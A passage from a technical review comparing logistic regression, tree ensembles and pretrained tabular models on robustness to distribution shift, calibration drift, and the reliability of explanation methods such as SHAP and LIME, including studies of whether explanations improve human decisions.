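In the training data, low blood pressure raises older patients' log-odds by 1.10, and no younger patient has low pressure. For a younger patient with low pressure, logistic regression adds the same 1.10 and predicts 8.5%. A tree that splits on age first predicts 3%, the rate among younger patients with normal pressure. A tree that splits on blood pressure first predicts 25%, the rate among older patients with low pressure. Logistic regression is right if low pressure raises the log-odds equally at every age. If low pressure is mostly harmless in younger people, 3% is closer.

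*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on gaps in their training data. One was LightGBM, a boosting method, and the other was a generalised additive model that adds up a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair of features. Both were used for regression, which means predicting a number such as a house price. In each dataset, a search algorithm looked for a region inside the data whose cases were hardest to predict from the rest. The researchers then trained both models without that region and tested them on it.

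This produced hard splits for 40 datasets. The researchers dropped 18 of them, mainly because both models failed completely or neither had any difficulty. They scored the models by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. On the remaining 22, the additive model's R² fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's on average (p = 0.006).

Two datasets account for more than 60% of that average, and the median advantage was only 0.12. But the additive model lost less on 18 of the 22 datasets, which would happen only about once in 460 times if neither model had an advantage.

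This is the best direct evidence that an additive structure helps in unfamiliar regions, but it is only indirect evidence for yes-or-no outcomes. The search found most of the hard regions with a nearest-neighbour model. Trees also predict from nearby cases, so the search may have favoured regions that are especially hard for them. The additive model was not small, as each of its curves combined splines with up to 64 joints. In Ebrahim's simulations with 200 rows, a simpler additive model had the largest calibration error of any method, so the additive model's advantage may not carry over to small tables.

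### Changes of population in TableShift

TableShift, the benchmark of 15 prediction tasks described earlier, tests models on real groups of people who were not in the training data. Tuned boosting models lost between 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, when predicting income in a new region, and 34.5 points, when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer the next question correctly.

Gardner and colleagues found that methods with higher accuracy on familiar groups also tended to be more accurate on held-out groups, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. No method consistently beat boosting, not even those designed to resist distribution shift. These results suggest that an analyst should choose the method that predicts best on familiar data.

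However, part of that correlation has a less interesting cause. The table shows the accuracy of four of the methods, first on familiar groups and then on held-out groups.

| Method | Child's blood lead | Home loan repayment | College completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosting) | 97.1%, 92.0% | 72.7%, 58.2% | 95.7%, 88.5% |
| LightGBM (boosting) | 97.1%, 92.0% | 64.7%, 42.1% | 93.9%, 82.2% |
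| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 97.1%, 92.0% | 74.5%, 43.1% | 94.8%, 85.9% |
| DRO (neural network trained for robustness) | 97.1%, 92.0% | 74.5%, 43.1% | 95.0%, 86.2% |

All four methods have the same scores on the blood lead task, as do nearly all the others, probably because they predicted a normal lead level for practically every child. Those predictions would be right for 97.1% of the familiar children and 92.0% of the held-out ones if 2.9% and 8.0% of them, respectively, had high levels. The difference between those two rates matches the researchers' measure of the change in event rate. The two neural networks probably also gave every borrower the same answer on the loan task.

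In such cases, the loss of accuracy reflects only the change in event rate. Across the benchmark, the size of the loss correlated at about 0.7 with the change in event rate. Accuracy on familiar groups and the change in event rate together explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy on held-out groups, though this is less impressive if some of the models had learned almost nothing.

The methods did differ in robustness on the college task, but even there the type of model was a poor guide to it. CatBoost lost 7.2 points and LightGBM 11.7, although both are boosting methods, and the neural networks' losses were between these two.

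TableShift did not test logistic regression, but the earlier *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) did, on eight datasets. It divided people into four groups by two characteristics, usually race and sex, and measured each model's accuracy in the group where it did worst. It compared 17 kinds of model across more than 340,000 combinations of settings. Forests and boosting matched or beat the methods designed for fairness or robustness on every dataset, except for two small differences that were not statistically significant. The tree methods also depended less on the choice of settings. The study mainly compared trees with these specialized methods, so it is weak evidence on whether trees are more robust than logistic regression.

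### Pretrained models on three of the tasks

In a 2026 study, Loza and colleagues ran nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks: voting (37,548 training rows), blood lead (11,807) and home loans (2,220). AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 between familiar and held-out groups, with the smallest loss on voting and the largest on blood lead. As in TableShift, models that ranked familiar cases better also tended to rank held-out cases better.

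These losses are hard to compare with TableShift's because the two studies use different measures. On the home loan task, TableShift's tuned boosting model lost 22.6 points of accuracy, whereas the pretrained models' AUCs fell by a few hundredths at most. A change in the event rate can lower accuracy while hardly affecting the AUC.

Chance may also explain some of the losses on the loan task. The familiar test group had only 278 borrowers, of whom about 71 had the rarer outcome. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, an AUC of 0.72 on this group has a standard error of about 0.04, which is about as large as the losses.

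Loza and colleagues also concluded that pretraining on real tables does not make a model more robust. They reported an average AUC loss of 0.019 for models pretrained on real data, 0.015 for a mixed group and 0.012 for models pretrained on synthetic data. But they put TabPFN-3 in the real-data group, although Prior Labs pretrained it only on simulated tables. They also put TabFM there, although they describe it as trained by Google on synthetic datasets. The groups therefore do not separate real from synthetic pretraining, so the comparison cannot show whether pretraining on real tables affects robustness.

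The comparison was also less even because TabFM and another model, LimiX, required too much computation to run on the voting task. Their averages therefore leave out the task with the smallest drops in performance. The study did not include logistic regression, so it cannot show whether pretrained models lose more or less performance than a simple one.

### Drift over time

A model's probabilities can also become inaccurate at the hospital that built it, because treatments, patients and record-keeping change over the years. Researchers call this calibration drift. In a 2017 study of it, Sharon Davis and colleagues trained seven models to predict acute kidney injury, using 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals, and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. The seven included regression models and flexible models, such as a random forest and a neural network.

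All the models kept their ability to rank patients by risk but came to overestimate that risk. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models, while it stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

The main cause was a change in how often kidney injury occurred, and flexible models have no automatic protection against that either. Davis and colleagues linked the difference between the methods to changes in how the features related to kidney injury. A random forest may also have picked up curved relationships that accounted for some of the change in patients.

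The Davis study contradicts the idea that simple models hold up better over time, but its models were trained on a full year of national admissions. A random forest trained on data with only 20 deaths would have started out much less accurate.

### Training for the worst case

Unlike the methods so far, which assume that the future will resemble the past, distributionally robust methods look for the model that does best under the worst change the analyst considers plausible. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, apply this idea to logistic regression. They consider how bad the model's predictions could become if the training patients' features were changed within a limit. Each one-unit change to feature j counts as γⱼ toward that limit, and the average total per patient may not exceed ε.

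If all the features are numerical, this contest between model and opponent reduces to an ordinary penalty. The method minimises

average loss + ε × max |bⱼ|/γⱼ

where the loss for each patient is minus the log-likelihood, bⱼ is the weight of feature j, and the maximum is over all features. Robustness to altered features therefore amounts to a limit on how strongly the model may rely on any feature that could easily change.

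The analyst sets γⱼ by estimating how far a feature might move. If a new reading has probability ρ of being within u units of what the old hospital would have recorded, then γ = −ln(1−ρ)/u. Suppose the analyst is 60% sure that blood pressure will be within 10 mmHg and 99% sure that age will be within one year. Then γ is 0.092 for blood pressure and 4.6 for age. With weights of −0.02 and 0.05, the ratios |b|/γ are 0.22 and 0.01. Only blood pressure, which has the larger ratio, affects the penalty, so the method shrinks its weight and leaves the weight for age alone. An ordinary ridge penalty does not account for which measurements are unreliable.

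Sun and colleagues tested the method on 13 public datasets with 132 to 12,960 rows. For each trained model, they made 5,000 copies of the test data with randomly shifted features. Compared with an earlier robust method that treats all features as equally likely to change, the new method at best had 36% lower calibration error on average across these copies, and 18% higher AUC. Its improvement over lasso logistic regression was smaller at very small budgets, and very large budgets made the model too cautious. The artificial changes followed the same kind of random process that the method assumes, but the method still did well when given slightly wrong probabilities.

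#### The cost when nothing changes

Making a model robust to change can lower its accuracy if the change never comes. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Justin, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) measures this loss for single decision trees on 12 datasets with between 47 and 3,196 rows. The method searches for the small tree that classifies the most training cases correctly under the worst feature changes possible within a set limit.

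On altered test data, the robust trees had up to 12.5% higher accuracy than ordinary optimised trees in the worst case and up to 4.9% higher on average. On unaltered data, at the budgets that worked best, they were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate on average. The largest average gain was no bigger than the typical loss, so a robust tree is worthwhile only if a shift is likely or the worst case matters much more than the average.

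The robust trees also got smaller as the opponent's budget grew. The median tree had four splits at the smallest budgets, two at moderate ones and none at the largest. A tree with no splits gives everyone the same prediction, so changing the features has no effect on it.

#### Adapting a pretrained model to the worst-off group

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) apply the same idea to pretrained networks in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. Their work addresses TabPFN-3's uneven accuracy across groups. In a simulation with four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training cases, the model's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was only 31% in the worst one.

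This happens because TabPFN-3 predicts by taking a weighted average of the training cases' known outcomes. For a test case from a large group, typically 97% of the weight went to training cases from the same group. For a case from a small group, only 23% did, so the prediction mostly reflected the outcomes of people in other groups.

Kim and colleagues sort the training cases with each outcome into clusters, which serve as estimated groups. They then retrain 8,320 of the network's parameters (0.016%) to reduce the error in whichever cluster has the largest error. This raised the share of small-group cases' weight that went to their own group from 23% to 56%. The table shows the effect on accuracy for several real prediction tasks.

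| Data | Worst group, before and after | Average over groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks | 47.9%, 72.6% | 73.8%, 79.3% |
| Income, trained and tested in the same state (three states) | 66.8%, 71.1% | 79.6%, 79.2% |
| Massachusetts alone | 77.0%, 70.9% | 83.0%, 80.0% |
| Income, trained in one state and tested in another (three pairs) | 64.2%, 68.3% | 78.2%, 78.5% |

The gains on the five benchmarks are large, but in Massachusetts the adapted model was worse even for the worst-off group, which the method is meant to help. TabPFN-3 already performed fairly well there, so there was less to correct.

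The apparent lack of any loss in average performance also needs careful interpretation, because the average counts groups equally however many people they contain. Kim and colleagues define four test groups by a characteristic and by the outcome, so people who had the outcome contribute half of the average even if it is rare. Suppose a model for the invented pneumonia table identifies four of the 20 deaths and 176 of the 180 survivors. With a lower cut-off, it might identify 14 deaths and 144 survivors. The average over the two outcomes would rise from 59% to 75%, but ordinary accuracy would fall from 90% to 79%.

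Some of the improvement on the benchmarks may have come from a similar shift towards predicting the rarer outcome. Lowering the cut-off has that effect without retraining the model or changing its predicted probabilities. Retraining for the worst group changes these probabilities, and the main results include only accuracy, so a hospital that needs correct risks would have to check an adapted model's calibration before using it.

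### Are simpler models more robust?

In a dissertation that brings together the studies of subgroups and of TableShift, Gardner concludes that "simple, standard models" with low error on familiar data were the most robust. This conclusion does not support logistic regression, because the standard models in those studies were mostly boosted trees, which were simple only compared with neural networks trained by special methods.

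The case for logistic regression itself is narrower. The model extrapolates a weighted sum to regions with no training cases, which works if the effects are additive. Dockès and colleagues object that this fails if the relationship is no longer linear outside the training range. In the kidney injury study, regression models also lost calibration faster than flexible ones.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from small training tables. TableShift required at least 1,000 cases, and the smallest of the three training sets in the study of pretrained models had 2,220. The robust logistic regressions and trees were trained on tables with a few hundred rows, but the researchers created the shifts artificially. They also mainly compared robust models with ordinary models of the same kind, rather than comparing simple models with flexible ones.

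Ebrahim's experiments are the closest test of this question because they evaluated both FLIC and pretrained networks, trained on as few as 200 real patients, on different groups of patients. On small tables, TabPFN-3.5 was usually better calibrated when the event rate stayed similar, but every method was poorly calibrated when the rate changed greatly.

For a hospital with 200 patients, the choice between logistic regression and a pretrained network matters less than whether the event rate at the new site matches the rate in the training data. The hospital can't check this from the training data with either model, but it can with a few hundred patient outcomes from the new site.

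## How each kind of model can be explained

A hospital that has checked a model against its own patients' outcomes may still have to justify single predictions to doctors, patients or a regulator. Suppose the model gives the 80-year-old man in the pneumonia example a 27% risk of death. Someone who asks for an explanation of that number may want any of four things:

- The calculation: the steps from the man's eight readings to 27%, clear enough to repeat by hand.
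- The reasons: the readings that put his risk above that of other patients.
- A way to change the prediction: the readings that would bring him below, say, 20%.
- The cause: whatever makes him likely to die, which a doctor might be able to treat.

Anyone with the weights of a logistic regression can work out why it made a prediction and which changes to the inputs would alter it. A forest or a pretrained network performs too many steps for a person to follow, so analysts apply a second method to the trained model to produce a post hoc explanation. Neither kind of model identifies causes. A model that predicts death, for example, learns only which readings tend to accompany it.

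### Reading a logistic weight

Researchers usually report a weight b as an odds ratio, e^b. The weight of 0.30 for diabetes in the pneumonia model gives e^0.30 = 1.35, so a diabetic patient's odds of death are 1.35 times those of an otherwise identical patient without diabetes. The weight of 0.05 for age gives an odds ratio of 1.05 per year, or e^0.5 = 1.65 per decade.

An odds ratio differs from the ratio of two risks. Diabetes raises the man's risk from 21% to 27%, a factor of only 1.26. The difference between the odds ratio and the risk ratio grows with larger weights. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) describes two people with risks of 10% and 25% and a feature with a weight of 1.61, which is an odds ratio of 5. One more unit of the feature raises the first person's risk to 36% and the second's to 62.5%. Neither risk becomes five times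 as high, and if 50% is the cut-off for "high risk", only the second person crosses it.

The odds ratio for a feature also depends on which other features the model contains, even those unrelated to it. Suppose a feature raises the risk from 10% to 50% in one half of the patients and from 50% to 90% in the other half. The odds ratio is 9 in both halves. If the model has no feature that distinguishes the halves, it estimates a rise from 30% to 70%, an odds ratio of 5.4. Two studies that include different features can therefore report different odds ratios for the same feature without either being wrong.

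Comparing weights within one model is also risky, because the size of a weight depends on the feature's unit. Care home residence has a weight of 0.60 and age has a weight of 0.05 per year, so residence looks 12 times as important. Analysts often multiply each weight by the feature's standard deviation to make the comparison fairer. If the standard deviation of age is 12 years, age scores 0.60. If a tenth of the patients live in a care home, residence has a standard deviation of 0.3 and scores only 0.18.

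Correlated features make individual weights unreliable. The earlier two pneumonia models, one using age alone and the other relying mostly on care home residence, predicted the same risks for typical patients with very different weights. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of r between two features multiplies the standard error of each weight by 1/√(1−r²). At r = 0.9 this factor is 2.3, so recovering the lost precision takes about five times as many rows. With 20 deaths, chance can easily give a harmful feature a negative weight.

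Penalties divide weight between correlated features by a rule that has nothing to do with medicine. Suppose two laboratory tests measure nearly the same thing and the best total weight for them is 1. Ridge penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is 1 if one test gets all the weight and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if they share it equally. Ridge therefore splits the weight, and each test has an odds ratio of 1.65 instead of 2.72. The lasso penalizes the sum of absolute weights, which is 1 either way, so it tends to keep whichever test happens to fit the sample slightly better and drop the other. It would be a mistake to conclude that the dropped test is irrelevant.

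Even a precisely estimated weight is not a causal effect. Medical papers often list the patients' characteristics in Table 1 and the fitted odds ratios in Table 2. In 2013 the epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named the mistake of reading all those odds ratios as the same kind of effect the "Table 2 fallacy". For example, diabetes damages the kidneys, which raises blood urea. The weight of 0.30 for diabetes compares patients with equal urea, so it leaves out the harm that diabetes does through the kidneys. If diabetes raised urea by 3 mmol/L on average, including that harm would add 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 to the weight, and the odds ratio for the total effect would be about 1.7 instead of 1.35.

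Treatment can reverse the sign of a risk factor's apparent effect. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) cites a finding by Caruana and colleagues that patients with asthma appeared less likely to die of pneumonia because hospitals had treated them more intensively. A doctor can spot such an error in a readable model, but only if they already know the medicine.

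### Can skilled people use the weights?

Dervovic and colleagues tested whether people can predict a small logistic regression's output from its weights. They invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase, and analysed the answers of the 36 who completed the training examples and enough of the questions. In each of six scenarios, participants saw a logistic regression with two features and a straight-line approximation of it, along with both models' weights, an input and the resulting risks. The researchers then changed one feature and asked whether each risk would rise or fall, and by about how much, choosing from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know".

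Participants did about equally well with both models on the direction of the change, because the sign of the weight shows it. On the size of the change, their success rate was lower with logistic regression (95% interval: 23 to 50 percentage points lower), and "don't know" was the most common answer. Only one participant found the logistic model easier to use, and the largest group chose neither.

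The test was harder than ordinary practice in that the researchers did not reveal what kind of models the weights belonged to, so participants had to infer the S-shaped curve from the training examples. Someone who knows that a model is a logistic regression and has a calculator can get the exact answer. The study is therefore better evidence that people cannot do the conversion by eye than that they cannot do it in ordinary practice.

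The proposed remedy keeps the fitted weights but replaces the S-curve with a straight line:

risk = 0.5 + total/5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

A weight of 1.61 then adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk. Across public credit and bankruptcy datasets, the change lowered AUC by at most 0.003 and raised the expected calibration error by about 0.005. But it works badly for rare events. The man's total of −1.0 gives a risk of 31% instead of 27%, which is tolerable, but the woman's total of −2.9 gives a risk of zero instead of 5%. Every risk below about 7% becomes zero, which would affect many of the patients in a table with a 10% event rate. On one set of loan data, about 80% of the predictions from the more complex straight-line models were exactly 0 or 1.

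### Score cards, small trees and additive models

Other models avoid mental arithmetic with exponentials by design. A score card gives whole-number points for yes-or-no conditions, and a short table turns the total into a risk. This one is invented for the pneumonia patients:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Over 75 | 1 |
| Systolic pressure 100 or lower | 2 |
| Urea above 10 mmol/L | 1 |
| Lives in a care home | 1 |

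| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 8% | 12% | 18% | 27% | 38% |

The man scores 4 and the woman 0. Underneath, this is still a logistic regression, with log-odds of −3 + 0.5 × points.

Rounding a model's weights is a poor way to choose the points on a scorecard. If an analyst rounded the eight weights of the pneumonia model to whole numbers, the 0.60 for care home residence would become 1 and the rest would become 0. RiskSLIM, by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, instead searches directly among whole-number weights for the set with the best log-likelihood, minus a penalty for each feature used, but the search can take a long time. FasterRisk, which Rudin and other colleagues published in 2022, first finds many good models with few features and decimal weights, then tries several multipliers for each before rounding. It returns a collection of nearly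 equivalent scorecards, and a doctor can choose the one that makes the most medical sense. On a small table the collection will be large, so the data would support many other scorecards about as well as the chosen one.

A reader can follow a small decision tree without doing any arithmetic. The earlier splits of the 200 patients give a tree with three final groups: 5% for patients of 75 or younger, 35% for older patients with a pressure below 100, and 12% for the remaining older patients. As with any tree, the prediction jumps at the cut-offs. The man gets 12% with a pressure of exactly 100, but would get 35% at 99.

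Standard algorithms choose one split at a time. Newer ones, such as GOSDT, search for the best small tree overall by minimising the error rate plus a fixed penalty for each final group. With a penalty of 0.01 and 200 patients, the search adds a group only if that reduces the number of misclassified patients by more than two. This objective can fail completely when events are rare. Most patients survived in all three groups above, so a tree that predicts the more likely outcome in each group would predict survival for everyone, and the search would remove every split. To avoid this, the analyst has to give missed deaths more weight than false alarms or optimise the predicted risks instead.

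Generalised additive models replace each straight line with a curve:

log-odds = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₈(x₈)

A doctor can see from a plot of the earlier blood pressure curve that both very low and very high pressures are dangerous, and that the odds at 90 mmHg are e^1.68 = 5.4 times the odds at 130 mmHg. To explain the prediction for one patient, the doctor reads eight log-odds values like this 1.68 and adds them.

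An explainable boosting machine fits these curves by boosting. It builds small trees that each use only one feature, cycling through the features thousands of times and taking a very small step each time. It then adds up all the trees for each feature into a single step-shaped curve. It can also add surfaces for a few pairs of features, which capture interactions but are harder to read. The curves have all the problems of weights, including correlation between features and the lack of causal meaning. They can also be noisy, and a bump based on three deaths looks as real on the plot as one based on 300.

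Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models like these rather than on post hoc explanations. People who still use forests or pretrained networks mostly rely on one method to explain them.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to predictions in 2017 under the name SHAP. The members are the patient's features, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and a reference, usually the average prediction. The calculation has three steps:

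1. Decide what happens to features that the model does not yet "know", usually by filling in values from other patients.
2. Reveal the patient's real values one at a time and record how much each one changes the prediction.
3. Repeat this for every possible order and average the changes for each feature.

Suppose a tree model uses only two conditions, being over 75 and having low blood pressure. It predicts 5% for a patient with neither, 10% for one who is only over 75, 5% for one who only has low blood pressure, and 40% for one with both. The patient being explained has both, and the reference patient has neither.

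| Order | Credit to age | Credit to low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 5% to 10%: 5 points | 10% to 40%: 30 points |
| Pressure first | 5% to 40%: 35 points | 5% to 5%: 0 points |
| Average | 20 points | 15 points |

The two credits add up to 35 points, the whole difference between 40% and 5%. For d features, the general formula is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d−|S|−1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of the other features and |S| is the size of the set. v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S have the patient's values and the rest have filled-in values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

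Lundberg and Lee justified the formula with three requirements. The credits must add up to the prediction, a feature that equals its reference value must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. Only Shapley values meet all three. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes v as given and does not determine which v to choose. If the reference in the example is instead a patient over 75 with normal pressure, age gets no credit and low pressure gets all 30 points, even though the model, the patient and the prediction are the same.

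#### SHAP for a logistic regression

For an additive model, a SHAP value is just the feature's own curve minus its average, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. In a logistic regression with independent features it is therefore

φⱼ = bⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

in log-odds. If the average age is 72, revealing that the man is 80 changes the expected total from 0.05 × 72 to 0.05 × 80, whatever else the model already knows. Every order gives age the same credit, 0.40. If the average pressure is 125, his reading of 100 adds −0.02 × (−25) = 0.50. Living in his own home contributes 0.60 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.06, because a tenth of the patients are in care homes.

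For a logistic regression, SHAP thus adds no information beyond the weights and averages, although it presents that information conveniently. The formula holds even for correlated features if the filled-in values ignore the correlation, as in the usual "interventional" version. It can fail for the "conditional" version, which fills in only values consistent with the features already known, and so would also credit an old patient's age for the higher chance of living in a care home. The formula also fails if the software computes SHAP values for probabilities instead of log-odds, because on the S-curve the effect of each feature depends on the others.

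#### SHAP for boosted trees and pretrained models

In a boosted model with interactions, a feature's SHAP value depends on the patient's other features, as the credit for age did in the two-condition example. Two patients of the same age can get different values for age, so no single weight or curve summarises its effect. Eight features have 2⁸ = 256 combinations to evaluate, but the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to get exact values much faster.

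A pretrained network has no such shortcut. Explaining one patient's prediction can take up to 25,600 predictions, because the missing values in each of the 256 sets of features are filled in from 100 reference patients. Since the network needs no refitting, an analyst can instead delete the unknown columns from the whole training table and predict again, which takes at most 256 runs. This measures something slightly different, namely how the prediction would change if the hospital had never recorded the feature.

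TabPFN-3 weights past patients to make each prediction, so an analyst could also explain a prediction by listing the patients with the largest weights, which trees do not readily allow. However, a doctor might see little resemblance between those patients and the new one.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a complicated model near one patient's record. It creates many random variations of the record, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to those predictions, giving the closest variations the most weight. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The analyst has to decide how close a variation must be to count heavily, and a different choice can give different coefficients.

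A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter the decision. For a logistic regression, finding one takes one line of algebra. A urea level 4.8 mmol/L lower would reduce the man's log-odds from −1.0 to −1.39, and so his predicted risk from 27% to 20%. For a forest, a program has to search for a similar case with a different prediction. With either model, the change alters the prediction but not necessarily the patient's outcome, because a treatment that lowers urea may not affect the underlying illness.

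*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects a loan application from a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and tells her that $14,000 in the account would have been enough. She plans to save the difference over two years, assuming that more than $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. If the model is a random forest, both assumptions can be false because its predictions change in many small steps, and she cannot find out from the explanation.

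### How explanations mislead

A basic test of an explanation is whether it stays similar for nearly identical cases. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier on two-dimensional data. For a small neural network, their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points and often contradicted each other. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that some of this variation may be faithful to the model, because a stable explanation would hide a real difference in how the model treats two similar patients. Whether instability is a fault depends on whether the reader wants to debug the model or learn about the disease.

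Günther and colleagues (2026) show how a doctor could misread SHAP values even without noticing any instability. In one heart-disease model, a 43-year-old had a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and most patients near that age had values between −0.3 and −0.1. In another, the 50 most similar patients included some of nearly the same age with values of opposite sign. In a third example, the plot of SHAP values rose neatly with age, but raising the patient's age alone lowered the predicted risk. The plot showed only the SHAP values for age, and those for other features, perhaps including chest pain during exercise, also changed with age.

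Feature rankings are also fragile. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports simulations with two correlated features. When their true weights differed by 0.10, their order by SHAP flipped 48% of the time with one version of SHAP and 34% with another. When the weights were equal, the order flipped about half the time, which is less worrying because equal features have no correct order.

A dishonest developer can hide a model's bias from LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP. Both methods explain a model by running it on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that could recognise such cases. The classifiers used a protected characteristic such as race to decide about real people and a harmless feature to decide about artificial ones, so the explanations pointed to the harmless feature. Publishing the weights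 of a logistic regression makes this trick impossible, because the same formula applies to every row, although a biased model can still use a stand-in for the protected characteristic, such as postcode.

Explanations that are not meant to mislead can fail in a similar way when the data change. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe two features that are always equal in the training data. If a model uses one and its explanation names the other, the explanation matches the model perfectly on that data but is wrong at a hospital where the features differ. The researchers fitted explanations to match the model under the worst of a range of shifts in the data, and these matched it better on people from other counties or groups.

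### What a SHAP value can prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a SHAP value can show how a prediction would respond to a small change in a feature. The value can be negative even when increasing the feature would raise the prediction. Suppose a model uses only urea, predicts a 20% risk for a patient, and would predict a higher risk if the patient's urea rose slightly. The SHAP value for urea is 20% minus the model's average prediction, so if the average is 10%, the value is +10 points. A second model makes the same predictions near this patient's urea level but gives high risks to patients with very low urea, so its average is 30% and the SHAP value is −10 points.

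The theorem generalises this. If a class of models is flexible enough for predictions away from the patient to be changed freely, a developer can give any feature any SHAP value without changing how the model behaves near the patient. No one can therefore guarantee doing better than a coin toss at telling, from SHAP values alone, whether a model's prediction rises or falls with a feature near the patient. The same holds for every method whose credits add up to the prediction and which, in a model without interactions, calculates each feature's credit separately.

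This describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and used each explanation method to predict, for 20 test cases each, whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the model's slope at the test case's values did much better on some datasets but failed on others. All these methods give the right answer for a linear model.

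An analyst can see more directly how a feature affects a prediction by changing the feature and running the model again. Trying 20 values for each of eight features takes 160 predictions. A formal guarantee requires far more. With ten features and a model that changes smoothly, detecting an effect of one percentage point with over 90% reliability takes about 20,000 predictions.

How much the theorem matters for small tables depends on how flexible the fitted model is. Günther and colleagues proved in 2025 that SHAP values carry no information about a decision tree's predictions if the tree may be arbitrarily deep, but do carry some if its depth is limited. The guarantee for limited depth may hold for boosted models, whose trees are shallow, and still be of little use, because a sum of 300 trees of depth three can be as complicated as a single tree 900 levels deep.

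Researchers who want to keep SHAP have proposed changing how its scores are reported or defined. Günther and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation card that gives the region in which the SHAP values stay nearly constant, along with the largest and smallest changes in prediction that actually occur when the feature varies. They proved that SHAP values with such a region are informative if the permitted variation is small enough. They also showed that if each value depends almost only on its own feature, the model is nearly additive in that region, and the plots can be read much like those of an additive model. When the range of actual changes is wide, the card carries a warning to the doctor not to use the plot. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, accept that current SHAP scores can mislead and propose a new definition that they say removes the flaws, though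 their evidence is preliminary.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Only experiments with people can show whether an imperfect explanation still helps. The most relevant experiment is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which used tabular data and professional users. It measured 3,735 decisions by 37 participants, including fraud analysts, who reviewed cases from five risk datasets. Participants saw a score from a logistic regression or a boosted model, either alone or with an explanation from one of eight versions of SHAP. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection.

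No version reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times those without an explanation, and none of the differences was significant. The estimates are imprecise. If analysts were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with a typical version could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 86%. However, the odds of reporting more confidence were higher with all eight versions, and about 1.5 times as high with three of them. More confidence without more accuracy can lead people to accept a model's mistakes.

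The usual tests of explanation quality did not predict this. Versions that scored better on computational measures, such as how quickly the model's confidence falls when the "important" features are removed, were not the ones participants found clearer.

Other recent studies mostly agree. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more often but not decide better. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which is what an explanation should encourage. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that people working with an AI outperformed the AI alone, but that explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's predicted probabilities. If so, a hospital may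 benefit more from calibrating its model than from explaining it.

Explanations did help people spot deceptive texts in an experiment reanalysed by *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025). All three types of explanation reliably improved decisions, but participants without explanations had done little better than someone with no information about the text. A doctor reading eight familiar measurements can judge much better unaided, so the gain may not carry over.

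An explanation's correctness only partly determines how well people understand a model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions about time series from highlighted regions. These regions overlapped with the true basis of the decision by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and a few who predicted accurately described the wrong rule afterwards.

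Heart-care staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised SHAP charts as quick and intuitive, although one clinician admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Another approved because the top feature was the one they would have guessed, which is a reason to trust the chart only if the guess was right.

A readable model does not guarantee better decisions. In experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that had two or eight features and visible or hidden weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that was useful. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing its large mistakes.

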